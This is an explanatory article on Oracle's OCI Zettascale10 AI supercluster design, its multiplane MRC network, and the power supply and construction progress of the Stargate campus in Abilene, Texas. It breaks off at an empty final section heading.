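# Oracle's OCI Zettascale10 supercluster and the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas

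## What Oracle announced and how it relates to Abilene

OCI Zettascale10 is a design for very large computing clusters that train and run artificial intelligence models. Oracle, the American software and cloud company, announced it on October 14, 2025. Customers can order clusters of this design through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), Oracle's business of renting out computing power. At the stated maximum, one cluster would link 800,000 processors from the chip designer NVIDIA. The design is closely tied to a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses chips that Oracle owns. Oracle sometimes treats the design and the campus as the same thing in its articles, though they differ in size and probably in chip generation.

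### GPUs, networks and the slowest transfer

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images, but they also suit training neural networks, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. One GPU would take far too long to train a leading model, so AI companies spread the work over many. A server holds a few GPUs along with ordinary processors and memory. Its network interface cards (NICs) turn data into signals on a cable and back again. The cables lead to switches, which read the address on each packet of data and send it out through the right port. A cluster is all of these servers, NICs, cables and switches working on one job as if they were one computer.

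Ordinary networking would slow such a machine down because the operating system at each end has to handle the data. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids this by letting one server read or write another's memory directly. Zeichick (2025) explains in *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron*, an article for Oracle's website, that supercomputers have commonly done this over InfiniBand, which requires specialized hardware. Zettascale10 instead uses RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which works over the Ethernet standard that most data centers already use.

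Network speed matters so much because large training runs are usually synchronous. In the simplest version, every GPU holds an identical copy of the model, works through a different batch of text and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs then exchange and average their results, and every copy applies the same average. No GPU can start its next batch until the last result has arrived and been averaged. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, a paper with corresponding authors at OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and NVIDIA, states that the slowest transfer sets the length of each round of communication. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also divide the model itself, which adds more exchanges within each step.

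Size makes this worse, because a fault rate that nobody would notice in a small cluster can leave a very large one idle much of the time. Suppose that each GPU makes one transfer per round, and that each transfer independently has a probability *p* of running late. The chance that at least one of *N* transfers delays the round is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a million, about one round in a thousand is late with 1,000 GPUs, nearly one in ten with 100,000, and more than half with 800,000. Real delays are not independent, since congestion tends to hit many transfers together, so these figures are only illustrative.

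Outright failures do more harm than delays. If a broken link crashes a training job, the operators must restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and they lose the work done since. Failures also become more common as a cluster grows. OpenAI says in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) that training its most advanced models depends on reliable networks that move data quickly between GPUs. The network also matters after training. According to the slides *MRC & MSCCL++*, communication between GPUs accounts for 10 to 40 percent of the time that language models take to produce answers. These problems are the background to Oracle's announcement, in which the company says much more about the network than about the chips.

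### The announcement of October 2025

Oracle (2025) announced Zettascale10 at AI World, its customer conference in Las Vegas, and called it "the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud". The press release describes clusters that connect hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs across several data centers and reach up to 16 zettaFLOPS of peak performance. A zettaFLOPS is 10^21 arithmetic operations a second. The clusters would draw several gigawatts of power, each gigawatt being roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

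Oracle plans to house the GPUs on large campuses, packing the equipment within a two-kilometer radius to reduce latency, the delay before data sent from one GPU reaches another. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal takes about 20 microseconds to cross the full four-kilometer width, not counting delays from switches. Spreading the same GPUs over distant cities would multiply the delay in every round of data exchange.

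Oracle said it was "now taking orders" for Zettascale10, with availability in the second half of 2026. Initial clusters "will target deployments of up to 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs", so that number is the upper limit on what a customer might order. The release uses the present tense in its opening paragraph, where Zettascale10 "connects" GPUs and "is" the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud, but further down it "will be available". NVIDIA's account of the announcement kept to the future tense, stating that the cluster "will deliver" up to 16 zettaflops.

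Oracle was already taking orders for Zettascale10 when it published the release, but the text comes with a broad disclaimer. According to that disclaimer, the text outlines Oracle's "general product direction", may not form part of any contract, and "is not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Customers should not rely on it in making purchasing decisions, and Oracle may change the features, timing and price at its discretion. Under these terms, neither the 800,000 GPUs nor the delivery date was a promise. In a second notice, Oracle classes statements about its plans as forward-looking and subject to material risks. Oracle attached the same product disclaimer to its previous cluster announcement, so its use here does not imply private doubts about Zettascale10.

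Oracle (2024) made that previous announcement on September 11, 2024, introducing what it called the first zettascale cloud computing cluster. The cluster offered up to 131,072 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and a stated peak of 2.4 zettaFLOPS. Customers could choose between RoCE and InfiniBand for the network. Smaller versions used older chips and were limited to 16,384 H100 or 65,536 H200 GPUs. Zettascale10 raised the advertised maximum number of GPUs about sixfold in 13 months. As with Zettascale10, Oracle called the 2024 cluster the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud while taking orders for it. The Blackwell chips were not yet available. Oracle seems to apply the title to the largest configuration it offers, whether or not anyone has built it.

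### The design and the campus

Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, the data center program behind much of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a venture that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Construction started in Texas. At Abilene, the data center developer Crusoe builds the campus, and Oracle owns the chips and supplies them to OpenAI as a cloud service.

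How much of Zettascale10 exists at Abilene depends on what the name covers, and Oracle has not been consistent about it. In the October release, Oracle called Zettascale10 "the fabric underpinning" the Abilene supercluster, meaning the network that joins the machines, and said that deployment of the architecture there was under way. The most specific claim in the release comes from Peter Hoeschele, vice president for infrastructure and industrial compute at OpenAI, the customer, who said that the "network and cluster fabric was developed and deployed first" at Abilene. Two days later Zeichick went further and wrote that the first Zettascale10 supercomputer "is based in Abilene".

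Hoeschele's version is the safest to rely on. He was not a neutral source, since he was speaking about a joint project in a supplier's press release, but OpenAI runs its models on that network and is in a position to know. His claim also concerns only the network. The same kind of network can be installed for 50,000 GPUs or for 800,000, and neither he nor Oracle gave a number for Abilene. Nothing in Oracle's announcement supports the conclusion that 800,000 GPUs were in Texas in October 2025, though readers could easily draw it from Zeichick's sentence and the headline figure together.

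Public evidence suggests that fewer GPUs are actually in use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its research vice president Aidan Clark said the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas Stargate site for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. 吕 (2026) reported the remark in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026), which summarizes an NVIDIA press release, adds that the chips were Blackwells in an OCI Supercluster, Oracle's general name for its large GPU clusters.

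"More than 100,000" is a minimum for one training run, and the campus may hold many more GPUs doing other work. That run is the largest single job at Abilene that OpenAI has described publicly, and it used more than an eighth of the Zettascale10 maximum. It might also have fit within the 131,072-GPU limit of the 2024 product. Abilene has shown that Oracle can supply a cluster on which OpenAI can train a leading model with more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not shown that the same network performs adequately at several times that size, where the problem of the slowest transfer is more severe.

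### What became of the product in 2026

Oracle's announcement did not specify which GPUs a buyer would get, mentioning only "next-generation NVIDIA AI infrastructure". A companion post added that Zettascale10 would use NVIDIA's next platform with BlueField-4, a processor that takes over networking, storage and security tasks from the server's main chips. BlueField-4 is also part of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in the week of the announcement that Oracle planned gigawatt-scale sites with Vera Rubin GPUs. This suggests that Zettascale10 would use Vera Rubin, but the stated peak performance fits less well. Sixteen zettaFLOPS over 800,000 GPUs gives 20 petaFLOPS each (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second), close to the 18 that Oracle's 2024 figures imply for a Blackwell, and one would expect a bigger gain from a new generation. Oracle may have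 calculated the peak using Blackwell, or kept open the option of delivering either chip.

Events in 2026 favored Vera Rubin. In June, *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported the first deliveries to large cloud companies, including Oracle. Each NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs, so a cluster of 800,000 GPUs would need about 11,000 racks. On October 27, NVIDIA and Oracle announced that the racks were generally available on OCI, so customers could rent them as a regular service. That date falls within the half-year Oracle had named for Zettascale10.

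Whether this was the arrival of Zettascale10 is less clear. The name does not appear in 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the October announcement or in the ServerNews trade report *NVIDIA и Oracle расширят инфраструктуру OCI на базе Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Both refer to OCI Superclusters. Oracle does the same in an undated post introducing "the next OCI Supercluster" on Vera Rubin, which has a peak of over 17 zettaFLOPS and the same Acceleron network architecture that Oracle advertised for Zettascale10. The most likely reading is that the design continues under the older family name, although Oracle does not say so in the post.

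General availability also doesn't show how large the cluster is. ServerNews describes a network that can scale to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but the expansion to several gigawatts was still a plan in October and in an Oracle text on the 2026 AI World conference, which CBINEWS published on November 2 as *打造 Oracle Cloud Infrastructure 的下一个十年* (2026). According to that text, Oracle added 850 megawatts of data center capacity in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, an amount it called astonishing. At that rate, a two-gigawatt cluster would take up all the capacity the company adds worldwide in about seven months. Not all of Oracle's future capacity will go to NVIDIA chips, because it plans to offer Google's TPU processors from 2027 and to build up to gigawatt scale with them over several years.

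OpenAI's own next block of computing capacity was not ready by late November. In a statement that EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) dates to November 20, Oracle described the Abilene campus as "nearly complete" and said that the handover of Vera Rubin racks at Shackelford, its next gigawatt-scale campus, was on track for the coming weeks. Oracle issued the statement to counter doubts about its finances, so it had every reason to present its progress favorably, yet it still described the handover as pending.

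A brief web and news search on December 6, 2026, found no report that Oracle had delivered a full 800,000-GPU Zettascale10 cluster, and no named customer for the product other than OpenAI. Large deals do not always become public, so this is weak evidence that none exists. ServerNews mentions that Oracle has leased 100,000 advanced accelerators to the Chinese company Tencent, but does not connect that lease with Zettascale10.

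## How the network connects the GPUs

Even the largest switches have only a few hundred ports, so a cluster of the size Oracle advertises needs thousands of switches. Oracle connects them using part of Acceleron, its suite of network software and architecture. Acceleron also covers storage connections and security rules, according to Oracle's product page. Its most important part for Zettascale10 is the "multiplanar" network between the GPUs, which uses several slower networks in parallel instead of a single fast one.

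### Several slow networks in place of a fast one

Each GPU has its own network interface card (NIC), which can send 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s). In a conventional design, one 800 Gb/s link connects the NIC to one switch. In a post on the multiplanar design, Oracle gives the example of a NIC with four 200 Gb/s links, each to a switch in a separate network, or plane. OpenAI describes a version with eight planes and 100 Gb/s links. In both versions, the NIC's total bandwidth is still 800 Gb/s.

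The planes share no switches and no control software, so a fault in one should not spread to the rest. Oracle can also update the switches in one plane while the others carry the traffic. The planes meet only at the NICs, so each NIC has to choose a plane for every packet, which is why Oracle calls the NIC a "mini-switch" in its press release.

A broken link does less damage in this arrangement. Before the change, according to OpenAI, a training job failed if the link between a NIC and its switch failed. A NIC with eight links keeps working if one fails, with an eighth less bandwidth. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* reports that one broken link between switches reduces a server's capacity by 3 percent with 800 Gb/s links and 0.4 percent with 100 Gb/s links.

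The drawback is the amount of cabling. A cluster of 131,072 GPUs with eight links each has over a million links from NICs to switches and the same number between switches. Oracle uses "shuffle cables", which fan out at both ends, to reduce bulk and the risk of wiring mistakes.

### How many GPUs two tiers can reach

Slower links also allow a larger network. A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, which engineers can divide into a few fast ports or many slow ones. A chip that handles 51.2 terabits a second (Tb/s) can provide 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, 256 at 200 Gb/s or 512 at 100 Gb/s.

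Each plane is a two-tier Clos network, in which lower switches connect to the NICs and upper switches connect the lower ones. If every switch has *k* ports, giving all NICs full bandwidth at once requires each lower switch to use half its ports for NICs and half for uplinks, one to each of *k*/2 upper switches. An upper switch can connect *k* lower switches, each with *k*/2 NICs, so a plane can reach *k*²/2 NICs. This is also the limit for the whole cluster, because every NIC has a link into every plane.

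A two-tier network of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 GPUs. Doubling the number of ports per switch quadruples that limit, so it rises to 32,768 GPUs with 256 ports and 131,072 with 512. Oracle's 2024 cluster also had a maximum of 131,072 GPUs, but it needed three tiers to connect them at 400 Gb/s each. A packet crosses at most three switches in a two-tier network and five in a three-tier one. For the same bandwidth, the two-tier multiplane design needs two thirds as many optical parts and three fifths as many switches as a three-tier network.

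The Zettascale10 maximum of 800,000 GPUs is about six times 131,072. Switches with twice the capacity would have 1,024 ports at 100 Gb/s and reach 524,288 GPUs. A single full-bandwidth two-tier network built from either kind of switch is therefore too small to connect all 800,000.

### Ways to reach 800,000

Oracle does not explain in its press release or engineering posts how it would close this gap. In its post on the multiplanar network, it mentions clusters of "131,072 GPUs and beyond" and two tiers "for most deployments", which allows for exceptions. In another post, on scaling past a single network, Oracle says Zettascale10 has "approximately 4×" practical scaling headroom, but does not give the baseline. If the baseline is 131,072 GPUs, four times that would again be 524,288.

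There are at least three ways to do it. The table gives the limits for the first two, assuming four NICs per server.

| Switch capacity | Links per NIC | Ports per switch | One two-tier network | Separate two-tier network for each NIC position | One three-tier network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.2 Tb/s | 4 × 200 Gb/s | 256 | 32,768 | 131,072 | 4.2 million |
| 51.2 Tb/s | 8 × 100 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 524,288 | 34 million |
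| 102.4 Tb/s | 4 × 200 Gb/s | 512 | 131,072 | 524,288 | 34 million |
| 102.4 Tb/s | 8 × 100 Gb/s | 1,024 | 524,288 | 2.1 million | 268 million |

A third tier would raise the limit to *k*³/4, which is more than enough, and Oracle has designed three-tier networks before. But in the October 2025 release, Oracle advertised that removing a tier lowers cost and makes delays more uniform. The largest clusters would lose those advantages if they used a third tier.

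Oracle could instead build a separate network, called a rail, for each NIC position. The first NIC in every server joins one network, the second joins another, and so on. Four NICs per server then allow four times as many GPUs. To reach a GPU in a different position, data first moves over the short-range links inside the server or rack.

OpenAI may already use a separate network for each NIC position. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking* describes a system called Cluster A, which has four 200 Gb/s planes and 51.2 Tb/s switches. A single two-tier network of that kind can connect at most 32,768 GPUs at full bandwidth, yet Cluster A ran a job on 50,000. The paper's monitoring software also treats each server as directly connected to 16 or 32 lower switches, one for every port on its four NICs. Separate networks for each NIC position would fit both facts and raise the limit to 131,072 GPUs,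 enough for the run of more than 100,000 that OpenAI described in September 2026. This is an inference, and upper tiers with less than full bandwidth could also explain the size of the Cluster A job.

Rails alone would not get today's switches to 800,000. They would with 102.4 Tb/s switches and eight planes.

The last option is to link several clusters. Zeichick describes Zettascale10 as spread over many data centers connected by high-capacity fiber, and the MRC engineers say they extended their addressing scheme to send packets between clusters. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that the NVIDIA Ethernet equipment Oracle chose has a "scale-across" feature for this purpose. However, links between clusters usually have less bandwidth than the networks inside them. Oracle's scaling post argues against such "blocking" designs, which cannot carry all possible traffic at full speed. They work well when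 engineers can arrange a job around the bottleneck, but a cloud company's customers run many different kinds of jobs.

Rails with newer switches fit Oracle's public descriptions best, because they keep the two tiers and full bandwidth. NVIDIA, which sells the equipment, says that multiplane networks can scale to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. So 800,000 GPUs are feasible in theory, but Oracle has not shown which layout it would use or how that layout performs.

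### How a transfer crosses the network

Hundreds of paths between two GPUs only help if traffic spreads evenly over them. Ordinary RoCE keeps each connection on one path, which the switches pick by a fixed calculation on the packet's address. The calculation doesn't account for how much data will follow, so two large transfers can end up on the same link while others are idle. In a post on traffic control, Oracle estimates that this limits traditional data center networks to around 60 percent of their capacity.

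The Abilene network uses Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), an extension of RoCE that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. When a connection opens, the sending NIC selects a set of paths to the receiver, typically 128 to 256, divided equally among the network's planes. It then rotates through the set, sending successive packets on different paths, a technique called packet spraying.

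Sprayed packets arrive out of order. Each one carries the memory address for its data, so the receiving NIC can write the data immediately. The receiver records which packets have arrived and reports the gaps. The sender then resends only the missing packets, whereas ordinary RoCE resends everything from the first missing packet onward. As Sohan, Spada and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*, the receiver limits how far ahead the sender can transmit, which keeps the record of arrivals small enough for the NIC to handle.

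If a queue builds up in a switch, the switch marks some of the packets passing through. The receiver returns each mark to the sender with the label of the packet's path, and the sender avoids that path for a while. The engineers turned marking off at the last switch before the receiver because a queue there usually means that many GPUs are sending to the same destination, and changing paths would not help.

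With packet trimming, a switch that would otherwise have to drop a packet cuts off the data and forwards the header at high priority. The receiver uses the header to identify the missing data and requests it again.

If not even a packet's header arrives, the packet was probably lost to a broken link or switch. The sender immediately stops using that path, replaces it with another on the same plane and resends the packet. Because the fault may be temporary, the NIC also sends small probe packets down the abandoned path and restores it if enough get through. MRC can detect and avoid a failed path within a few tens of microseconds. OpenAI says a conventional network could take seconds, or even tens of seconds, to settle on new routes.

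In most networks, the switches find those new routes themselves by exchanging messages about which links work. OpenAI and Microsoft turned this off because the switches and MRC both reacted to the same failure. MRC would move traffic off a broken path, and the switches would then change the routes and unbalance the traffic again. The sender now writes the full route into the packet's address as a list of switches, using a standard called SRv6 (segment routing over IPv6). Each switch finds its own number, shifts the address to bring up the next one, and looks that up in a table that almost never changes. Because the routes are fixed, the operators know exactly which links a test packet crosses. Their monitoring software tests every link once a millisecond.

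MRC also abandons a standard feature of RoCE networks, in which a congested switch signals its neighbors to pause so that packets aren't lost. The pause can also hold up traffic bound for elsewhere. In a test with 16 servers, seven sent data to one destination while an unrelated transfer ran at the same time. That transfer lost about 25 percent of its speed under ordinary RoCE with a single connection, and none under MRC.

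Oracle's scaling post nevertheless describes the Zettascale10 planes as "lossless", a term for networks that use such pauses. The wording may be loose, or the standard product may differ from the Abilene network. Oracle supplies its own control software and NIC firmware with its AI clusters but lets "key customers" write their own. Results with MRC may therefore not apply to every Zettascale10 buyer.

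### Evidence from large training jobs

The best evidence comes from *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking*, published in May 2026, which describes four clusters but does not identify any of them as Abilene. Cluster A is the most likely match. It uses NVIDIA's GB200 Blackwell chips and four 200 Gb/s planes, as in Oracle's example. Some of its switches use Broadcom chips, for which the engineers developed SRv6 support with the switch maker Arista. Oracle names Arista as a partner in deploying MRC. But Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers also run MRC on GB200 chips, so the match is only an inference.

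An optical transceiver, which converts electrical signals to light and back, malfunctioned in a lower switch during a 50,000-GPU training job on Cluster A. Its four links, three of which led to servers in the job, went down and came back in quick succession. Throughput for the whole job fell by about 25 percent during the minute of failures, then returned to normal without a crash or restart.

Trouble at three of the job's roughly 12,500 servers slowed all the rest. The drop was about what one would expect if the slowest NIC lost one of its four links. MRC turned a likely crash into a brief slowdown, although the slowest transfer still held up the whole job.

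Failures higher in the network did less harm. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, the operators had to reboot four upper switches. One had stopped forwarding packets although it still appeared to be running. About a quarter of the connections lost packets, some 580,000 in all, and throughput dipped until the NICs moved traffic to other paths. The reboot itself did not affect the job. On Cluster A, links between switches failed and recovered several times a minute with almost no effect, so the operators gave repairing them low priority.

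These incidents come from real training jobs, which makes them more convincing than a laboratory test, but there is no matching job without MRC for comparison. The view that similar failures would once have stopped training therefore rests on the operators' experience. The larger of the two jobs also used less than a tenth of Oracle's maximum number of GPUs.

On Cluster B, which has eight planes, engineers measured one server sending data to another at about 770 Gb/s, or 96 percent of the theoretical maximum. Tiny messages took 5.09 microseconds between servers on the same lower switches and 6.54 microseconds through an upper switch. These tests had little competing traffic. A test on 42,000 GPUs still reached 92 gigabytes a second (736 Gb/s) per NIC, but each server exchanged data only with a neighbor, which is less demanding for the network than having every GPU send to many others.

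The engineers had no large system for comparing MRC with ordinary RoCE, so they used 64 AMD GPUs with 400 Gb/s NICs. In one test, the GPUs passed data around a ring to add up their results. With large messages, RoCE on a single connection generally achieved half the possible speed because transfers collided. RoCE was faster with sixteen connections, but still slower than a single MRC connection over 256 paths. When the engineers dropped 0.1 percent of packets at random, MRC hardly slowed on large messages, while RoCE performed poorly. At 1 percent, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC fell to about a third of the intended speed.

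The gap was smaller when every GPU sent data to many others. In that test, RoCE barely slowed with large messages and 0.1 percent packet loss. MRC ran on four planes and RoCE on one, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the protocol and how much from the extra planes. The results do support using MRC with multiple planes, as Abilene does, but collisions and stragglers are mostly absent at 64 GPUs and would be more common in a very large cluster.

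The NIC remains a weak point because all four of its links share a single transceiver. If the transceiver fails, even briefly, every link drops and the connections break. The engineers have seen this happen in large jobs but call it rare. A different optical design might prevent it. Oracle has since worked on the problem in software. At the end of October, *Oracle adds AI networking upgrades to Acceleron* (Salivio, 2026) reported that the additions included changes to how AI jobs respond to network faults. Oracle's product page describes a communication plug-in that supports failover when a link or NIC fails, but includes no test results.

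This evidence comes from companies that built MRC, several of which also sell the NICs and switches that run it. They chose which incidents to publish, but they did report the 25 percent slowdown and the transceiver problem. They also released the specification, so other companies can test the protocol themselves.

### Distance and optical parts

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of cable, and faster switches cannot shorten that time. Crossing a campus of the maximum width takes 20 microseconds, about three times the entire 6.54-microsecond delay on Cluster B. In Oracle's 2024 network, going up one tier added up to 3 microseconds, the same delay as 600 meters of fiber. On a campus this large, the placement of the buildings can therefore affect the delay more than a tier of switches does, which is the main reason for Oracle's two-kilometer limit.

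Distance also increases the amount of data in transit. At 800 Gb/s, a NIC sends about 4 megabytes in the 40 microseconds a signal takes to cross the campus and return. The sender must be able to resend any of it, and in a network that pauses traffic to avoid losses, the switches need room to store data already on the way.

Oracle mentions only delay as a reason for the limit, but the price of optical parts may be another. In an older article on clusters of 100,000 H100 GPUs, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote that ordinary long-range transceivers reach about 500 meters to 2 kilometers, and that those for longer distances cost over ten times as much.

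Oracle also saves power with simpler transceivers. A conventional transceiver contains signal processors that clean up the data at each end of a link. Newer switch chips can do much of this work themselves, so Oracle uses "linear" transceivers with fewer processors or none. Oracle estimates that this saves 4 to 7 watts per transceiver, or 250 to 500 watts for a switch with 64 of them, not counting the reduced need for cooling. An eight-plane network for 131,072 GPUs has 6,144 switches, so it would save 1.5 to 3 megawatts in total. That is 12 to 23 watts per GPU, a small fraction of the roughly one kilowatt that a Blackwell GPU draws.

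## Power and construction at Abilene

A Blackwell GPU draws about a kilowatt, well under half of the electricity a data center must supply for it. The rest powers other equipment in and around the racks and removes the heat. IT power is the electricity that computing equipment uses, including processors, memory and network switches. Facility power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. When fully equipped, the eight buildings at Abilene need 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which brings total facility power to about 1.2 gigawatts (GW).

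Companies quote both IT power and facility power, often without saying which they mean. In March 2026, Converge Digest described the first two buildings as 100 MW each and the finished campus as 1.2 GW. Eight buildings of 100 MW would total only 800 MW, so the 100 MW figure is presumably IT power and the 1.2 GW figure facility power.

### From the grid to the racks

The campus connects to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. Crusoe publicly said the campus would draw mainly on the region's renewable energy, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview.

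Two substations lower the voltage of the incoming power. The smaller one, rated at 200 MW, dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), a timeline of the site by the research group Epoch AI, treats this substation as sufficient for the first two buildings. But by Epoch AI's figures, those buildings could need 294 MW of facility power at their peak, so they may have used some gas power or run below their limit at first. The second substation, rated at 1 GW, looked nearly finished in January 2026 and complete in July. The substations' combined rating of 1.2 GW matches the needs of all eight buildings.

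The campus also has a gas power plant. The state's air permit file, *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), lists five Titan 350 turbines of 38 MW each and five GE LM2500 turbines of 34.1 MW each, about 360 MW in total. A plan of the plant shows the GE turbines feeding Building 1 and the Titans feeding Building 2. Either group could power its building at full load, but together they could power less than a third of the campus. The file also lists 62 diesel generators totaling about 170 MW, each expected to run for no more than 100 or 150 hours a year. If the grid failed, more than half of the campus would have to shut down. Training jobs can restart from a checkpoint, so an outage harms them less than it harms a service with users waiting for answers.

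How much the campus relies on gas is uncertain. The permit file lists the turbines' expected operation as up to 8,760 hours a year, or every hour, but Crusoe told the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight that they would serve only as backup. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* includes thermal images from late March 2026 that show one turbine running, possibly for a test. Epoch AI's April 2026 review, *OpenAI Stargate*, described the supply at the time as a mix of gas and grid power. Cleanview suggests that the turbines may have been the main supply at first and would become backup as the grid connection grew, which would reconcile these accounts.

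The electricity powers large single-story buildings. The drawing of Building 2 shows about 485,000 square feet (45,000 square meters) in four wings around a central core. The racks turn almost all of their power into heat, which a liquid carries to chillers outside. The 24 fans on each chiller blow the heat into the air, and the liquid flows back to the racks. Many other data centers evaporate water for cooling. This closed loop doesn't, but it uses more electricity, especially in a Texas summer. Facility power at Abilene is about 1.4 times IT power, compared with a typical ratio of 1.3 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

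### How much power each GPU needs

Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs and needs about 103 MW of IT power, or 2.06 kilowatts (kW) per GPU. Including cooling and losses, Epoch AI estimates that each building uses 147 MW, or 2.94 kW per GPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts IT power at about 1.74 times the power of the GPUs alone for this type of server. On that basis, each GPU uses about 1.2 kW, the other computing equipment 0.9 kW, and cooling and losses another 0.9 kW. The simpler optical parts in Oracle's network save about one percent of the IT power.

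Oracle's deliveries provide a check. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes the company as saying it delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. Oracle had delivered 42 percent of the site's capacity when The Next Web reported on its results in June, and 75 percent by September 10. The difference is about 272 MW, or 2.08 kW for each of the 131,000 GPUs. The total is also consistent, since about 69,000 GPUs in the spring, 131,000 in the summer and 100,000 in the first two buildings add up to the 300,000 that six buildings should hold.

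The same figures show that the 50,000 GPUs per building are individual GPUs, not NVIDIA's GB200 "superchips", which contain two GPUs each. With 50,000 superchips, a building would have 100,000 GPUs and only about 1 kW for each GPU and its share of the other equipment, which is less than the GPU alone needs.

The table extends the calculation to the largest cluster that Oracle advertises.

| | GPUs | IT power | Facility power |
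|---|---|---|---|
| One Abilene building | 50,000 | 103 MW | 147 MW |
| Whole Abilene campus | 400,000 | 824 MW | 1.2 GW |
| Zettascale10 maximum with Blackwell GPUs | 800,000 | 1.6 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Zettascale10 maximum with GPUs of 1.8 kW each | 800,000 | 2.5 GW | 3.6 GW |

With Blackwell chips, the maximum configuration needs twice as much power as the Abilene campus, which is consistent with Oracle's description of the clusters as "multi-gigawatt". That is slightly more than is planned for any of the seven American Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April review. The largest, in New Mexico, has a planned facility power of 2.2 GW.

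A newer generation of GPUs would probably widen the gap, because recent GPUs have tended to draw more power each, though they also do more work per watt. If each chip drew 1.8 kW, 50% more than the Blackwell figure, and the overheads stayed the same, Abilene's 824 MW could run only about 263,000 GPUs (last row of the table). But the overheads may change. Chips that tolerate warmer cooling liquid, for example, would need less chilling.

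Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including the chips. That rate gives about $31 billion for Abilene and $63 billion for 800,000 Blackwell GPUs. It is a general rate for AI data centers, so the actual cost to Oracle and Crusoe could be quite different.

### What satellite images can show

Much of the public record of progress at Abilene comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers compare satellite images with permits and company statements. To estimate power, they count the chillers and the fans on each one. They convert the count into cooling capacity using a formula based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, and multiply that by a typical overhead factor to get facility power.

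The method is approximate, since a chiller's true capacity can be twice or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, the estimates have been between 77 and 118 percent of figures from other evidence. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The power figures for Abilene are more reliable than estimates based on fans alone because they also draw on other evidence. Six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. The figure of 103 MW of IT power per building comes from Crusoe and agrees with the total Oracle later gave for six buildings.

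Dates are harder to estimate because an image can show a finished roof and a full set of chillers, but not whether the racks inside are running. The estimates therefore rely on clues such as the number of parked cars, the due dates in regulatory filings and how long earlier buildings took.

### Progress and delays

The table follows Epoch AI's record, with two further statements by Oracle from June and November 2026.

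| Date | Progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing starts | Satellite images |
| June 2025 | First GB200 racks arrive | OpenAI statement |
| September 26, 2025 | First building in operation | Images and a Crusoe announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | Second building in operation | State filing and images |
| April 22, 2026 | 200 MW in operation | Oracle statement |
| June 2026 | 42 percent of capacity delivered | Oracle statement |
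| September 10, 2026 | Six buildings delivered, 618 MW | Oracle statement |
| November 1, 2026 | Last two buildings in operation | Epoch AI estimate |
| November 20, 2026 | Campus "nearly complete" | Oracle statement |

The first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, which is fast for a 100 MW building, but the campus has taken longer than outside observers expected. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, which requires seven buildings. At the end of July, Epoch still listed only four in operation.

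The April review put completion in the third quarter of 2026 and counted four buildings as already operational. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is two buildings. Epoch AI has since changed the operational date for the third and fourth buildings to May 23. Even that looks slightly early, because four buildings would be half the capacity and Oracle had delivered 42 percent in June. Crusoe's target was less ambitious by March, when Converge Digest reported that it planned to reach 1.2 GW by the end of the year.

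Epoch AI extrapolated its November 1 start date for the last two buildings. In March, Building 8 looked about as advanced as Building 3 had the previous September, so the researchers assumed it would also need seven more months. They had based that figure on an April start for Building 3, but their record now has it starting in late May. The same reasoning would now put Building 8's start in late November. Oracle gave no date on its September call, and its November 20 description of the campus implies that some work remained. There is therefore good evidence that about 300,000 GPUs are on site, while the full 400,000 are likely but unconfirmed.

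### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

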